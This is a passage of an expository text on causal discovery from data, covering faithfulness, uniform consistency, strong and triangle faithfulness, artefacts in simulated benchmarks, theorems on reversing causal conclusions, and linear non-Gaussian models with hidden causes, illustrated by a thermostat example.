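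*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines 2005) shows how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph when there are no hidden variables, feedback or biased samples. With N variables, N − 1 experiments are enough if each randomises a single variable. If each can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 are enough, and in the worst case necessary. For 16 variables, that means 15 experiments randomising one variable at a time, 7 randomising up to four together, and 5 with no limit.

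Five experiments can be enough for 16 variables if we assume faithfulness. We number the variables from 0 to 15 and write each number in binary, with four digits. In the first experiment we randomise the variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. In the fifth we randomise nothing and use the independences to find out which variables are linked. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every linked pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and not the other. If the link is still there in that experiment, the arrow runs from the randomised variable to the other one; otherwise it runs the other way.

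### Identifiable questions can still be hard

All these results about observational data concern identifiability, that is, whether different answers ever produce the same distribution. But an inquirer has only a sample from the distribution, and for some identifiable questions, such as Cover's question of whether the chance of heads is rational, no method succeeds.

Causal questions are seldom that bad, but many are hard in the same way as asking whether a coin is fair. Suppose we know that X has no causes and that X and Y have no common cause, and we want to know whether X affects Y linearly. The question is identifiable, because the two are correlated if X affects Y and uncorrelated if it does not. But an ordinary test would need about eight million records to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.001, and the true correlation may be smaller still. Effects that almost cancel,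 or noise that is almost Gaussian, can make whole graphs just as hard to tell apart.

Testing whether two variables are independent given a third is harder still. Boeken and colleagues point out that if the third variable varies continuously, every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it in the weak topology for which the conditional independence holds. The statistically verifiable hypotheses are the open ones in this topology, so conditional dependence is not verifiable without further assumptions. Boeken and colleagues prove that consistent tests exist if probabilities vary smoothly enough with the variables, and that with such tests the PC algorithm meets the weakest of the four standards, pointwise consistency, for all the faithful distributions.

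## Why can no fixed sample size guarantee the right causal graph?

In linear Gaussian models, the PC algorithm is pointwise consistent if its assumptions hold, meaning that its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. But a researcher with 5,000 records needs to know the chance of error with 5,000 records. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that if the time order of the variables is unknown, or if there may be hidden common causes, no method can guarantee a low chance of error at any fixed sample size under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone. Pointwise consistent methods exist in these cases, but uniformly consistent ones do not. Scheines and his coauthor Spirtes had defended faithfulness in their 1993 book with Glymour.

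### An almost exact cancellation

In the house with the thermostat, faithfulness fails because the window's direct effect of −0.3 on the temperature exactly offsets its effect through the heating. If the direct effect were −0.29 instead, the window and the temperature would have a correlation of 0.01, the distribution would be faithful to the true graph, and the PC algorithm would eventually find the right answer. But a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 80,000 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01. With 1,000 observations, it misses the correlation about 94% of the time, and the algorithm then returns the same wrong graph as when the effects cancel exactly.

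With a large enough sample, the algorithm detects the correlation and keeps all three links but directs none of them, because all complete graphs over three variables are Markov equivalent. It therefore gives a definite but wrong answer on the smaller sample and correctly concludes from the larger one that the data cannot settle the directions.

A closer cancellation takes longer to detect:

| Direct effect of window on temperature | Correlation of window and temperature | Observations for an 80% chance of detecting it | Effect of heating on temperature |
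|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 0.01 | 80,000 | 0.6 |
| −0.299 | 0.001 | 8 million | 0.6 |
| −0.2999 | 0.0001 | 800 million | 0.6 |

Whatever sample size the researcher chooses, some faithful version of the house will fool the algorithm at that size.

### Why a cleverer method cannot help

The same reasoning applies to every method. Consider the rival model, in which the window and the temperature are independent causes of the heating. It is faithful to its own graph, so a uniformly consistent method would have to return that graph with a chance above 95% at some sample size *N*, fixed in advance. Now take a version of the true house whose direct effect is so close to −0.3 that *N* observations from it look almost exactly like *N* observations from the rival. The method wrongly returns the rival graph for this house too, with a chance of almost 95%. A larger *N* would not help, because we could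 move the direct effect even closer to −0.3.

Similarly, no fixed number of flips can settle whether a coin is exactly fair. But calling a coin fair when its chance of heads is 50.0001% is a very small mistake. Robins and colleagues therefore use a more lenient form of uniform consistency that ignores small mistakes. The researcher picks a size δ, and wrongly reporting no effect counts as a mistake only if the true effect is at least δ. There is also no limit on how often the method may return "no conclusion", as long as it tends to settle on a definite answer in at least one situation.

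Tests for correlation between two variables can meet this standard because a correlation that is hard to detect is small, but tests of causal effects cannot, because an effect can be large even when the correlation is tiny. This is the main difference between causal questions and ordinary statistical ones, and is why the theorem matters in practice.

In the leading example, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a later measure of disease, and a hidden factor may affect both. If X and Y are uncorrelated, faithfulness implies that smoking does not cause the disease. If they are correlated, the hidden factor might be responsible, so the right response is to draw no conclusion. A pointwise consistent method can report no effect when the sample correlation is below a slowly shrinking cutoff, such as √(ln *n* / *n*), and otherwise draw no conclusion.

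Suppose smoking has an effect of 0.72 on the disease, and the hidden factor has an effect of 0.9 on smoking and −0.8 on the disease. Since 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, the effects cancel, and the faithfulness assumption rules this case out. If we change −0.8 to −0.79, faithfulness holds, but the correlation between smoking and the disease is only 0.009. With 10,000 people, the cutoff for detecting a correlation is about 0.03, so the method will very probably report that smoking is harmless.

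### Rain, harvests and prices again

The problem can arise without hidden common causes. In the example of rain, fertiliser, harvests and wheat prices, the PC algorithm found every arrow when it knew exactly which independences held. Here are two models of those four variables, with every variable scaled to have variance 1:

| Effect | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on harvest, and fertiliser on harvest | 0.5 each | 0.26 each |
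| Rain on price, and fertiliser on price | None | −0.4 each |
| Harvest on price | −0.8 | None |
| Price on harvest | None | −0.59 |

The correlations implied by the two models differ by at most 0.004, so a few thousand records would not be enough to tell the models apart. Yet a policy that increased the harvest would lower the price in the first model and leave it unchanged in the second. We can make the correlations match as closely as we like by slightly adjusting the second model's effects.

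Anyone who knew that harvests come before prices would rule out the second model. Robins and colleagues prove that without knowledge of the time order, there is no uniformly consistent test of whether the effect of harvest on price equals a given non-zero value. If there may also be hidden variables, then in linear Gaussian models there is no uniformly consistent test of one variable's effect on another, whatever other variables the researcher measures.

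In the smoking example and a similar one, there is also no confidence interval that covers the true effect 95% of the time in every situation and eventually excludes the false values. These results don't depend on how a method works, so they apply to methods that score whole graphs as well as to those that test independences.

The theorem does not apply to two kinds of study. In a randomised experiment, the treatment effect equals a difference between groups, which ordinary statistical methods can estimate. Uniformly consistent tests also exist if the researcher knows the time order and has recorded every common cause, provided that the common causes take only a few values. If they vary continuously, or take a number of values that grows with the sample, a uniform guarantee needs further assumptions, for instance that risks change smoothly with age.

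A Bayesian might reply that, for any fixed and smooth prior, the prior probability of the models that could produce misleading samples of size *n* tends to zero as *n* grows. But the outcome depends on how probable the Bayesian considers hidden common causes. Robins and Wasserman showed in 1999 that if the prior probability of having no hidden common cause is small enough relative to the sample size, the evidence for or against an effect never becomes decisive. An epidemiologist who is almost sure that something unmeasured affects both smoking and health will therefore learn little from finding that smoking and health are uncorrelated.

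### Strong faithfulness

One way to restore uniform consistency is to exclude near-cancellations as well as exact ones. A *partial correlation* is the correlation between two variables with certain others held fixed. In a linear Gaussian model, it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given those others. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, call a distribution *λ-strong-faithful* to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness.

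They prove that for any λ above zero, the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent without modification, even if there are hidden common causes. This is because there are only finitely many partial correlations, and each is now either zero or larger than λ. Ten variables, for example, have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 sets of other variables to hold fixed, which gives 11,520 partial correlations. Suppose λ = 0.1. With 10,000 observations, the chance that all 11,520 estimates fall within 0.05 of the true values is above 99%. A researcher who treats every estimate below 0.05 as zero then gets the whole pattern of independences right, and that pattern determines the group of equivalent graphs.

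In the house example, strong faithfulness with λ = 0.1 excludes every direct effect of the window between −0.4 and −0.2, because the correlation between window and temperature would be too small. It also excludes direct effects between about −0.1 and 0.1, because the arrow itself would be too weak. Zhang and Spirtes point out that λ cannot be arbitrarily large. If three independent variables affect a fourth, their squared correlations with it add up to at most 1, so the three correlations cannot all exceed about 0.58 in absolute value.

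One defence of the assumption is that a smaller λ excludes fewer models, so for any graph and any smooth prior, we can make the prior probability of the excluded models as small as we want. But the sample size needed to detect a correlation of λ grows in proportion to 1/λ², so this defence is only useful if the share of excluded models falls quickly as λ does.

### How much does strong faithfulness exclude?

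Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, worked out how large that share is for linear models with Gaussian noise of variance 1, in which each arrow's effect is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The unfaithful models form surfaces with no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes a layer around each surface, and these layers do have volume. Even three variables that are all linked to one another give six surfaces, one for each partial correlation, and some are curved.

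For some types of graph, Uhler and colleagues proved a lower bound on the excluded share. If the links form a tree with all arrows pointing away from one variable, then *p* variables have *p* − 1 arrows, each with probability λ of being weaker than λ. The share is therefore at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(*p* − 1). If the links form a single ring, effects can also cancel, which raises the exponent from 9 to 46 for ten variables. If one variable affects eight others, all of which affect a tenth, effects can cancel in over a thousand ways, which raises the exponent to 1,032. For graphs without a special shape, Uhler and colleagues generated 10,000 random graphs at each density and counted how many violated the assumption.

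| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | At least 61% excluded | At least 8% | At least 0.8% |
| Single ring | At least 99% | At least 37% | At least 4% |
| One variable affecting eight, which all affect a tenth | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | At least 64% |
| Random graph, two links per variable on average (simulated) | Nearly 100% | About 90% | About 70% |
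| *Observations for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of λ* | *800* | *80,000* | *8 million* |

For a random sparse graph, even a λ that requires millions of observations excludes most models. The excluded share grows with the number of variables and links.

To test whether the excluded models are mostly those with very weak effects, which a researcher could accept missing, Uhler and colleagues required every effect to be at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the excluded share for trees, reduced it less for rings, and barely changed it for the graph with eight intermediate variables, where strong effects along many paths can still cancel.

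The PC algorithm does not need the full assumption, because it never computes most of the partial correlations. When Uhler and colleagues applied the assumption only to those that matter for deciding which variables to link, the excluded share fell slightly. They argue that this weaker condition and a similar one about colliders are essentially necessary for the algorithm to be uniformly consistent.

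The percentages depend on an arbitrary choice, since nobody knows how causal effects are distributed in nature. A distribution with more weight near zero would exclude more models, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would exclude fewer. A model also counts as excluded if a single partial correlation is too small, though an algorithm that misjudges one partial correlation may still get most of the graph right. The percentages therefore show that a guarantee for the whole graph usually rests on an implausible assumption, not that the PC algorithm gets most arrows wrong most of the time.

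### Forbidding near-cancellation only in triangles

Spirtes and Zhang looked for a weaker assumption in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2014). They had shown earlier that a failure of faithfulness can go undetected only if it involves cancellations among three variables that are all linked to one another. It should therefore be enough to forbid near-cancellations in such triangles, since other failures can be detected from the data.

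*k-triangle-faithfulness* applies to linear Gaussian models. Take any three variables X, Y and Z that are all linked, and let *e* be the effect along the arrow between X and Z. The assumption has two parts:

- If Y is not a collider between X and Z, the partial correlation of X and Z is at least *k*|*e*| in absolute value, whatever set of variables without Y we hold fixed.
- If Y is a collider between X and Z, the same is true for every set that contains Y.

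In the house, the heating is not a collider between the window and the temperature, so the correlation between the window and the temperature must be at least *k* times the size of the window's direct effect. With a direct effect of −0.29 and a correlation of 0.01, this requirement fails for any *k* above about 0.035.

Unlike strong faithfulness, k-triangle-faithfulness allows very weak arrows. If the window's effect on the heating is only 0.01 and its direct effect on the temperature is −0.01, the correlation between window and temperature is 0.006 − 0.01 = −0.004. Strong faithfulness with λ = 0.1 excludes this model, but k-triangle-faithfulness with *k* = 0.1 allows it, since 0.004 is more than a tenth of 0.01. A method that misses such an arrow makes only a small mistake about effects, so the assumption suits a researcher who wants accurate effect estimates and does not mind missing the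 weakest arrows.

Spirtes and Zhang propose a cautious variant of the PC algorithm. It removes links in the same way but treats a missing link as provisional. It classifies a variable as a collider or a non-collider only if all the relevant tests agree, and otherwise marks the case as ambiguous. It then checks whether the resulting graphs satisfy the Markov condition. If any graph fails, it returns "unknown" for every effect. If they all pass, it estimates the effects on variables whose links it could direct and returns "unknown" for the remaining links. Spirtes and Zhang prove that the chance of any estimate being off by more than a chosen amount tends to zero uniformly as the sample grows, if there are no hidden common causes, the number of variables is fixed, and no variable is almost determined by the others.

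This guarantee allows the method to return "unknown" very often. If the true graph links every pair of variables, the method can never direct an arrow. It is also slower than the PC algorithm, and some of its tests hold so many variables fixed that they have little power. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their weaker assumption is much more likely to hold than strong faithfulness, or whether the new method is more accurate in practice.

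### Simulated data that reveal the answer

A method without a uniform guarantee might still work well on the samples researchers have. They usually test this by simulating data from a known graph and checking how much of the graph the method recovers.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the variables' variances reveal their causal order in common simulations. (DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is the usual name for a causal graph.) Researchers typically draw a random graph, give each arrow an effect between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and add noise. Each variable then inherits variance from its causes and adds some of its own. For example, in a chain of three variables with effects of 1 and noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting by variance recovers the causal order.

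To measure how often this works, Reisach and colleagues calculated the fraction of paths along the arrows that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. In their simulations, which used the usual settings with 10 to 50 variables and 1,000 observations, the average was above 0.94, compared with 0.5 by chance.

They then built a deliberately naive method, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent continuous methods, which find a graph by adjusting all the effects together until they fit the data. When they rescaled every variable to have variance 1, the naive method did no better than one that orders the variables at random. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise also did far worse, and the continuous methods recovered neither the true graph nor its group of equivalent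 graphs.

The variance of a measured variable depends on its units. Temperatures have more than three times the variance in Fahrenheit that they have in Celsius, so a method that relies on variances could reverse an arrow when a researcher switches scales. In a widely used set of measurements of proteins in human immune cells, variance increased along 57% of paths, which is close to chance. The PC algorithm and DirectLiNGAM do not depend on units.

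Rescaling the data does not remove every clue to the direction of the arrows. In the chain with variances 1, 2 and 3, the first two variables have a correlation of about 0.71 and the last two about 0.82, and rescaling leaves correlations unchanged. A rule that points the arrows in the direction of increasing correlation does better than chance on simulated chains, even though a chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent and Gaussian data from either one can fit both. The rule works because the simulation draws every effect size from the same range, which may not be true of effects in nature.

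Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) report in *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* that other researchers have since changed how they generate data to avoid these clues, but that simulated data are still much simpler than real data, so simulations overestimate how well methods perform. Many simulations also generate data with exactly the kind of model that the method being tested assumes.

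### What happens with real data

Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on learning causal graphs from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. A fifth of the papers used only purely synthetic data, and 62% used some real data. Of the real datasets, 80% had 20 variables or fewer. Of the papers that used real data, 35% used only the protein measurements mentioned above.

That dataset covers 11 proteins and other molecules, and researchers usually compare a method's graph with a consensus network based on earlier biological studies. But the network differs between papers, biologists have not settled whether it is right, and many papers leave out its feedback loops. Results have levelled off at about 12 errors, counting each arrow that a method adds, omits or reverses. When the best methods all differ by about the same amount from a network that may itself be wrong, the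 comparison does little to show which method is better.

Researchers who know the effects of experiments could test a method without knowing the true graph, by checking whether the method predicts those effects. The protein dataset includes several experiments, and newer datasets record what happens to cells when biologists switch off each of hundreds of genes. Yet Brouillard and colleagues found that 89% of the studies whose real data included experiments did not use them this way.

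Real data also violate the assumptions behind the guarantees. Brain recordings capture a few thousand neurons out of billions, so there are far more hidden common causes than recorded variables. Genes form feedback loops with one another, and so do neurons. Instruments that measure gene activity often record a zero when the activity is low, and an intervention meant to switch off one gene can directly affect others. Each of these violations can mislead a method even if the sample is enormous, in addition to the problem that Robins and colleagues identified.

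PC-type methods have had some successes. Spirtes and Zhang mention that Marloes Maathuis and her colleagues applied them to biological data and confirmed some of the predicted causes by experiment. Brouillard and colleagues find that practitioners mostly use these methods to explore data and do not treat the resulting graphs as established. This is reasonable, because the methods can suggest experiments but cannot show how likely they are to be wrong.

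### Checking a method without knowing the graph

Researchers who can neither experiment nor consult a trusted graph have had little way to tell whether a causal discovery method works on their data. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, propose a check that needs only the data. They choose two variables, X and Y, and run the method once without Y and once without X, so neither run includes both. They then combine the two graphs to predict how X and Y are related, and compare the prediction with the data. Finally, they average the errors over every pair that allows a prediction.

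Suppose a method, given only the window and the heating, draws an arrow from window to heating. Given only the heating and the temperature, it draws an arrow from heating to temperature and reports no hidden common cause. The only graph that fits both answers is a chain from window to heating to temperature. In a chain of linear effects, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. In the house where the window has a direct effect of −0.29 on the temperature, those correlations are 0.5 and 0.455, so the correlation between window and temperature should be about 0.23. It is actually 0.01, which is evidence against the method.

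Schkoda and colleagues prove that for continuous variables, the two partial datasets alone can never determine how X and Y are related, or even whether their correlation is positive or negative. A good prediction therefore depends on the causal assumptions. The researchers judge whether an error is too large by comparing it with the error of a simple prediction rule that uses no causal information. Philipp Faller and others had earlier checked for contradictions between a method's graphs for different subsets of the variables, but gave no guidance on how much contradiction was too much.

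The prediction error was correlated with the accuracy of the method's graphs, but this evidence also comes from simulations, so it is not yet clear how well the check works on data that break the usual assumptions. A method can also pass the check and still be wrong about arrows that no prediction depends on.

The check cannot detect the mistake that the PC algorithm makes in the house example. The algorithm's graph has one arrow from the window to the heating and another from the temperature to the heating. If a method returns these two arrows when given one pair of variables at a time, they fit this collider, but they also fit a chain from window to temperature to heating and a chain from temperature to window to heating. The three graphs imply different relations between the window and the temperature, so there is no single prediction to compare with the data.

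## Must a reliable method reverse its causal conclusions?

Given 1,000 observations of the house with the thermostat, the PC algorithm will probably report that the room's temperature affects the heating. Given a much larger sample, it will correctly conclude that the data do not determine the direction. If the researchers then record one more variable, it can report that the heating affects the temperature. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, proved that in linear Gaussian models every pointwise consistent method can reverse its conclusions in this way. They call these reversals flips.

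### A lamp in the corner

Suppose the window's direct effect on the temperature is −0.29, so that the two have a correlation of 0.01. The house also has a lamp in a far corner, which is unrelated to the window or the heating but warms the room very slightly. Its correlation with the temperature is 0.001.

Let the PC algorithm treat a correlation or partial correlation as zero when its estimate is below √(ln *n* / *n*), where *n* is the number of observations. At each of these sample sizes, the algorithm returns the result shown with a chance above 95%:

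| Observations | Cutoff | Links found | Verdict on heating and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | Window–heating and heating–temperature | The temperature affects the heating |
| 1 million | 0.0037 | Also window–temperature | Linked, direction unknown |
| 100 million | 0.0004 | Also lamp–temperature | The heating affects the temperature |

The lamp does not change the first two conclusions. With 100 million observations, the algorithm finds that the lamp is linked to the temperature but independent of the heating. If the temperature affected the heating, the lamp would affect the heating too, so the arrow must run from heating to temperature.

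### Why no convergent method can avoid this

A different method might reach these verdicts at other sample sizes, but it could not avoid the reversal. We can see why, and get a second reversal, by adding a fifth variable, a boost button on the boiler. We then consider any pointwise consistent method in three possible houses.

1. **The simple house.** The window and the temperature are independent causes of the heating, and the lamp and the button affect nothing. Every graph that fits this house has an arrow from temperature to heating, so at some sample size *N*₁ the method must report that arrow with a chance above 95%.
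2. **The lamp house.** This is the house in the table, where the heating affects the temperature. We can choose the window's direct effect so close to −0.3, and the lamp's effect so weak, that *N*₁ observations look almost exactly as they would in the simple house. The method still reports an arrow from temperature to heating at *N*₁. But since it converges, it must report an arrow from heating to temperature at some larger size *N*₂, again with a chance above 95%.
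3. **The button house.** The window, the heating, the temperature and the lamp are all linked to one another, the temperature affects the heating, and the button has a very slight effect on the heating. We can choose this house so close to the lamp house that the method behaves almost identically in the two at *N*₁ and at *N*₂. At some still larger size *N*₃, it must report an arrow from temperature to heating.

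In the button house, the method therefore reports the right arrow, then the wrong one, then the right one again.

The button house's distribution can be so close to the lamp house's because a graph that links every pair of variables can produce any Gaussian distribution, whichever way its arrows point. Some model in which the temperature affects the heating therefore matches the lamp house's distribution exactly. A few tiny changes make that model faithful. The button's slight effect then determines the direction of the arrow between temperature and heating, because the button is correlated with the heating but independent of the temperature.

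Each further reversal uses up one variable that had seemed unrelated to the rest, so the number of such variables is the only limit on the number of reversals. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that this is hardly a limit in practice, since researchers can always find another variable with no noticeable correlation to those they have measured. The theorem also covers variables with finitely many values, and it applies both to methods that score whole graphs and to those that use Bayesian probabilities.

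The reversals can involve large effects. Turning up the heating by one unit warms the room by 0.6 in the lamp house but not at all in the button house.

### Are the reversals a fault?

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that a method is not at fault for reversals that no convergent method can avoid, and that the best methods make only those. They do not conclude that researchers should stop trying to learn causes from observational data. Genin's *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (2018) applies the same principle about reversals to inquiry in general.

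To compare methods by this standard, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson add up every drop in a method's chance of returning each answer as the sample grows. A complete switch from one answer to another adds 1. They ran four published algorithms 100 times at each sample size on data simulated from a linear Gaussian model that forces two reversals. The algorithms were PC; CPC, a cautious variant of PC; FCI, which allows for hidden common causes; and GES, which scores whole graphs. The first three reversed their conclusions twice, as the theorem predicts. GES dropped the true arrow but did not readily report the false one until Kelly and Mayo-Wilson slightly changed some of the effects.

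CPC and GES came close to the unavoidable total of 2. PC and FCI exceeded it because their chance of reporting the true arrow briefly rose and then fell again at around 10,000 observations. At that size, PC failed to detect certain dependences in about a third of the runs. It then assumed that the sample was faithful to some graph and deduced a direction without checking the remaining independences. The direction happened to be right, but the opposite arrow fitted the data just as well, with no more links. A method can avoid the extra fall by waiting in such cases, and CPC makes the additional checks needed to identify them.

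This standard helps to choose between algorithms, but it gives no reason to trust the causal arrow that the better algorithm currently reports. If the owner of the lamp house relies on the result from 1,000 observations, they will wrongly believe that the heating does not warm the room. It does little to help the owner that every other convergent method could have made a similar mistake.

The theorem also applies only to methods that converge. A researcher who never directs an arrow in a linear Gaussian model never has to reverse one, but she gives up directions she could eventually have learned from the data. This may be a sensible choice if acting on a wrong arrow would be much worse for her than having no arrow at all. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's defence is meant for researchers who want to know the direction and accept that they may have to change their minds.

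The other ways to avoid reversals need stronger assumptions. Strong faithfulness excludes the near-cancellations that cause reversals, but for many graphs it also excludes most models. A Bayesian can choose a prior that makes reversals improbable, but that assurance then comes from the prior.

### Steady progress on the graph

Genin proved a result that seems to contradict the flipping theorem. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, the problem of finding the group of Markov equivalent graphs that contains the true one is progressively solvable, which means that some method's chance of returning the right group never falls by much as the sample grows.

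The two theorems concern different questions. In the button house, a method that finds the right group in the end goes through these stages:

| Sample size | Group of graphs | Arrow between temperature and heating |
|---|---|---|
| *N*₁ | Wrong, too few links | Right |
| *N*₂ | Wrong, still too few links | Wrong |
| *N*₃ | Right | Right |

The chance that the method picks the right group is near 0 at *N*₁ and *N*₂ and near 1 at *N*₃, so it never falls much. The chance that it picks the right arrow starts near 1, drops to near 0 and then recovers. At *N*₁ the method is right about the arrow only because it has missed several links. The question of whether an odd or an even number of coins are biased shows the same pattern.

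Genin's progressive method lists the groups so that a graph comes before any other that entails only some of its independences. For each position *i* on the list, it tests the hypothesis that the true group is among the first *i*, and it returns the group at the first position whose test does not reject. Each test is designed so that its chance of a correct verdict never falls by more than α/2^*i* as the sample grows. These permitted falls add up to at most α, so the method's chance of returning the true group never falls by more than α. This gives a meaning to the error rates of the many tests inside a search algorithm. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had admitted that they could not interpret those rates in the ordinary way.

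He also proved that a progressive method must favour simplicity. If the bound is 5% and the lamp is unrelated to everything else, the method has at most a 5% chance of returning any particular group that adds a link to the lamp and can imitate the truth. A method that exceeded this limit could drop the right answer in a situation where the lamp does have a tiny effect.

Besides the Markov condition and faithfulness, the theorem assumes that a countable list of events with boundaries of probability zero is enough to describe each variable. Variables with finitely many values or a smooth distribution meet this condition. But for continuous variables, the general statement now looks too strong. Boeken and colleagues, including Genin, later proved that without further assumptions, no test of conditional independence that uses measurements of finite precision is consistent if the variable held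 fixed varies continuously. The earlier theorem is safe for variables with finitely many values and for linear Gaussian models, where each independence amounts to an equation that still holds in the limit. Those are the two cases that Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's theorem covers, so the contrast between the group and the arrow remains.

### When the noise is not Gaussian

The flipping argument works only if a fully linked graph can produce the same distributions whichever way its arrows point. This is not true of linear models with non-Gaussian noise, because their distribution determines the whole graph if there are no hidden common causes.

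Genin and Mayo-Wilson worked out in 2020 how much this helps a researcher with a finite sample, and Genin's *Success Concepts for Causal Discovery* sets out their results. If we know that two variables are linked, the direction of the arrow is statistically decidable. Reversals are then avoidable, because a method whose chance of reporting a wrong arrow never exceeds 5% cannot have a high probability of reversing itself.

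If the two variables may be unlinked, the question has three answers and is progressively solvable but not decidable. The same is true, for the same reason, of asking which of two coins, if either, is biased. A weak enough arrow looks like no arrow, just as a slight enough bias looks like fairness.

No method is uniformly consistent for either question, because very weak arrows in opposite directions produce almost the same data. The guarantee also requires the effects to be no larger than some known bound, which may be as large as the number of particles in the universe, but it does not require faithfulness.

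The proof shows that similar distributions must come from similar causal effects. Suppose that X and U are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and that Y = X + U, so X affects Y. Could models in which Y affects X come arbitrarily close to this distribution? Each such model would have the form X = *b*Y + noise, with the noise independent of Y.

1. Since the effects are bounded, we can pick out a sequence of these models in which *b* approaches some limit *b**.
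2. In each model, X − *b*Y is independent of Y. If two variables with smooth distributions are dependent, then all pairs close enough to them are dependent too. So if the models approach the original distribution, X − *b**Y must be independent of Y in the original.
3. But no value of *b** achieves this. In the original, X − *b**Y equals (1 − *b**)X − *b**U, which is correlated with Y unless *b** is one half. If *b** is one half, the remainder is (X − U)/2. This is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it: when Y is close to 2, X and U are both close to 1, so the remainder is close to 0.

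Models with the reversed arrow therefore stay at least a fixed distance from the true distribution, so a large enough sample will rule them out. If the noise were Gaussian, (X − U)/2 would be independent of Y, and the last step of the argument would fail.

Genin and Mayo-Wilson extend the argument to any number of variables. If the distributions of a sequence of models approach that of a given model, then the effects of some of those models must approach its effects. A model with an arrow from Y to X has an effect of exactly zero from X to Y, and a sequence of zeros cannot approach a non-zero effect.

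Existing algorithms don't take advantage of this. Genin and Mayo-Wilson applied DirectLiNGAM to a simulated chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, in which X₁ is a random whole number from 1 to 20 and each later variable adds 0 or 1 at random. With 50 observations, the algorithm directed the second link correctly 55% of the time and wrongly 45%. With 5,000, it was right 92% of the time. An algorithm that suspended judgement on the smaller sample could have avoided most of these errors.

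### Hidden common causes bring the reversals back

When there may be hidden common causes, the distribution no longer determines the size of every effect. *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2019) shows that it still determines the causal order of the observed variables if effects never cancel, so two models that produce the same distribution must agree on whether X affects Y, directly or through other variables.

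In *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* (2021), Genin proved that a pointwise consistent method for this question exists but that the question is not statistically decidable. His counterexample compares two models. In the *direct model*, X affects Y and there are no hidden common causes:

X = U₁ + (Z₁ + Z₂) and Y = X + U₂ + (Z₁ − Z₂).

U₁ and U₂ are non-Gaussian, Z₁ and Z₂ are Gaussian with the same variance, and all four are independent. The sum and difference of Z₁ and Z₂ are therefore independent, so the noise in X is independent of the noise in Y, as the model requires. Neither noise term is Gaussian, because each includes a non-Gaussian part.

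In the *hidden-cause model*, Y affects X, and Z₁ and U₂ are hidden variables that affect both:

Y = U₁ + U₂ + 2Z₁ and X = Y − U₂ − Z₁ + Z₂.

Substituting for Y in the second equation gives X = U₁ + Z₁ + Z₂, as in the direct model. Substituting for X in the direct model likewise gives Y = U₁ + U₂ + 2Z₁. The two models therefore produce the same data, but raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit in the direct model and has no effect on Y in the hidden-cause model.

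The hidden-cause model violates two of the assumptions, because Z₁ and Z₂ are Gaussian and U₂'s effect on X through Y exactly cancels its direct effect. If we add a trace of non-Gaussian noise to Z₁ and Z₂ and change U₂'s direct effect from −1 to, say, −0.999, the model meets every assumption and its data stay almost the same.

If the direct model is true, a convergent method must at some sample size have a chance above 95% of reporting that X affects Y. We can make the repairs so small that this chance stays above 95% at that sample size when the hidden-cause model is true and the report is wrong. Therefore, no convergent method can bound its chance of reporting the wrong direction. With more hidden variables, we can repeat the construction to force more reversals, and the number of hidden variables is the only limit on how many.

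The problem arises because the researcher doesn't know how many hidden variables there are. The direct model needs none and the hidden-cause model needs two. Genin proved that if the researcher knew exactly how many the distribution requires, models with opposite directions would no longer come arbitrarily close to each other. With enough data, a researcher can establish that some hidden common cause is needed, but never that none is, because a hidden cause may have effects too small to detect.

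Researchers keep finding cases in which data determine causal effects despite hidden causes. Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in lvLiNGAM from Higher-Order Cumulants*, proved that in linear non-Gaussian models one proxy, a variable that carries information about the hidden cause, can be enough. A single instrument, like the cigarette tax, can also be enough, even with more than one treatment. These results concern identifiability, and Genin's example shows that identifiability need not provide a bound on error.

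### Noise without Gaussian parts

Genin considered three ways to restore decidability. One is to strengthen faithfulness to exclude near-cancellations, which has the drawbacks already described. Another is to assume that the noise is not even approximately Gaussian. He finds this hard to justify, because noise is often the sum of many small independent influences, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

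He prefers to assume that the noise has no *Gaussian component*. A variable has a Gaussian component if it is the sum of two independent parts, one of them Gaussian. In the direct model, the noise in X has the Gaussian component Z₁ + Z₂, and the example would not work without it.

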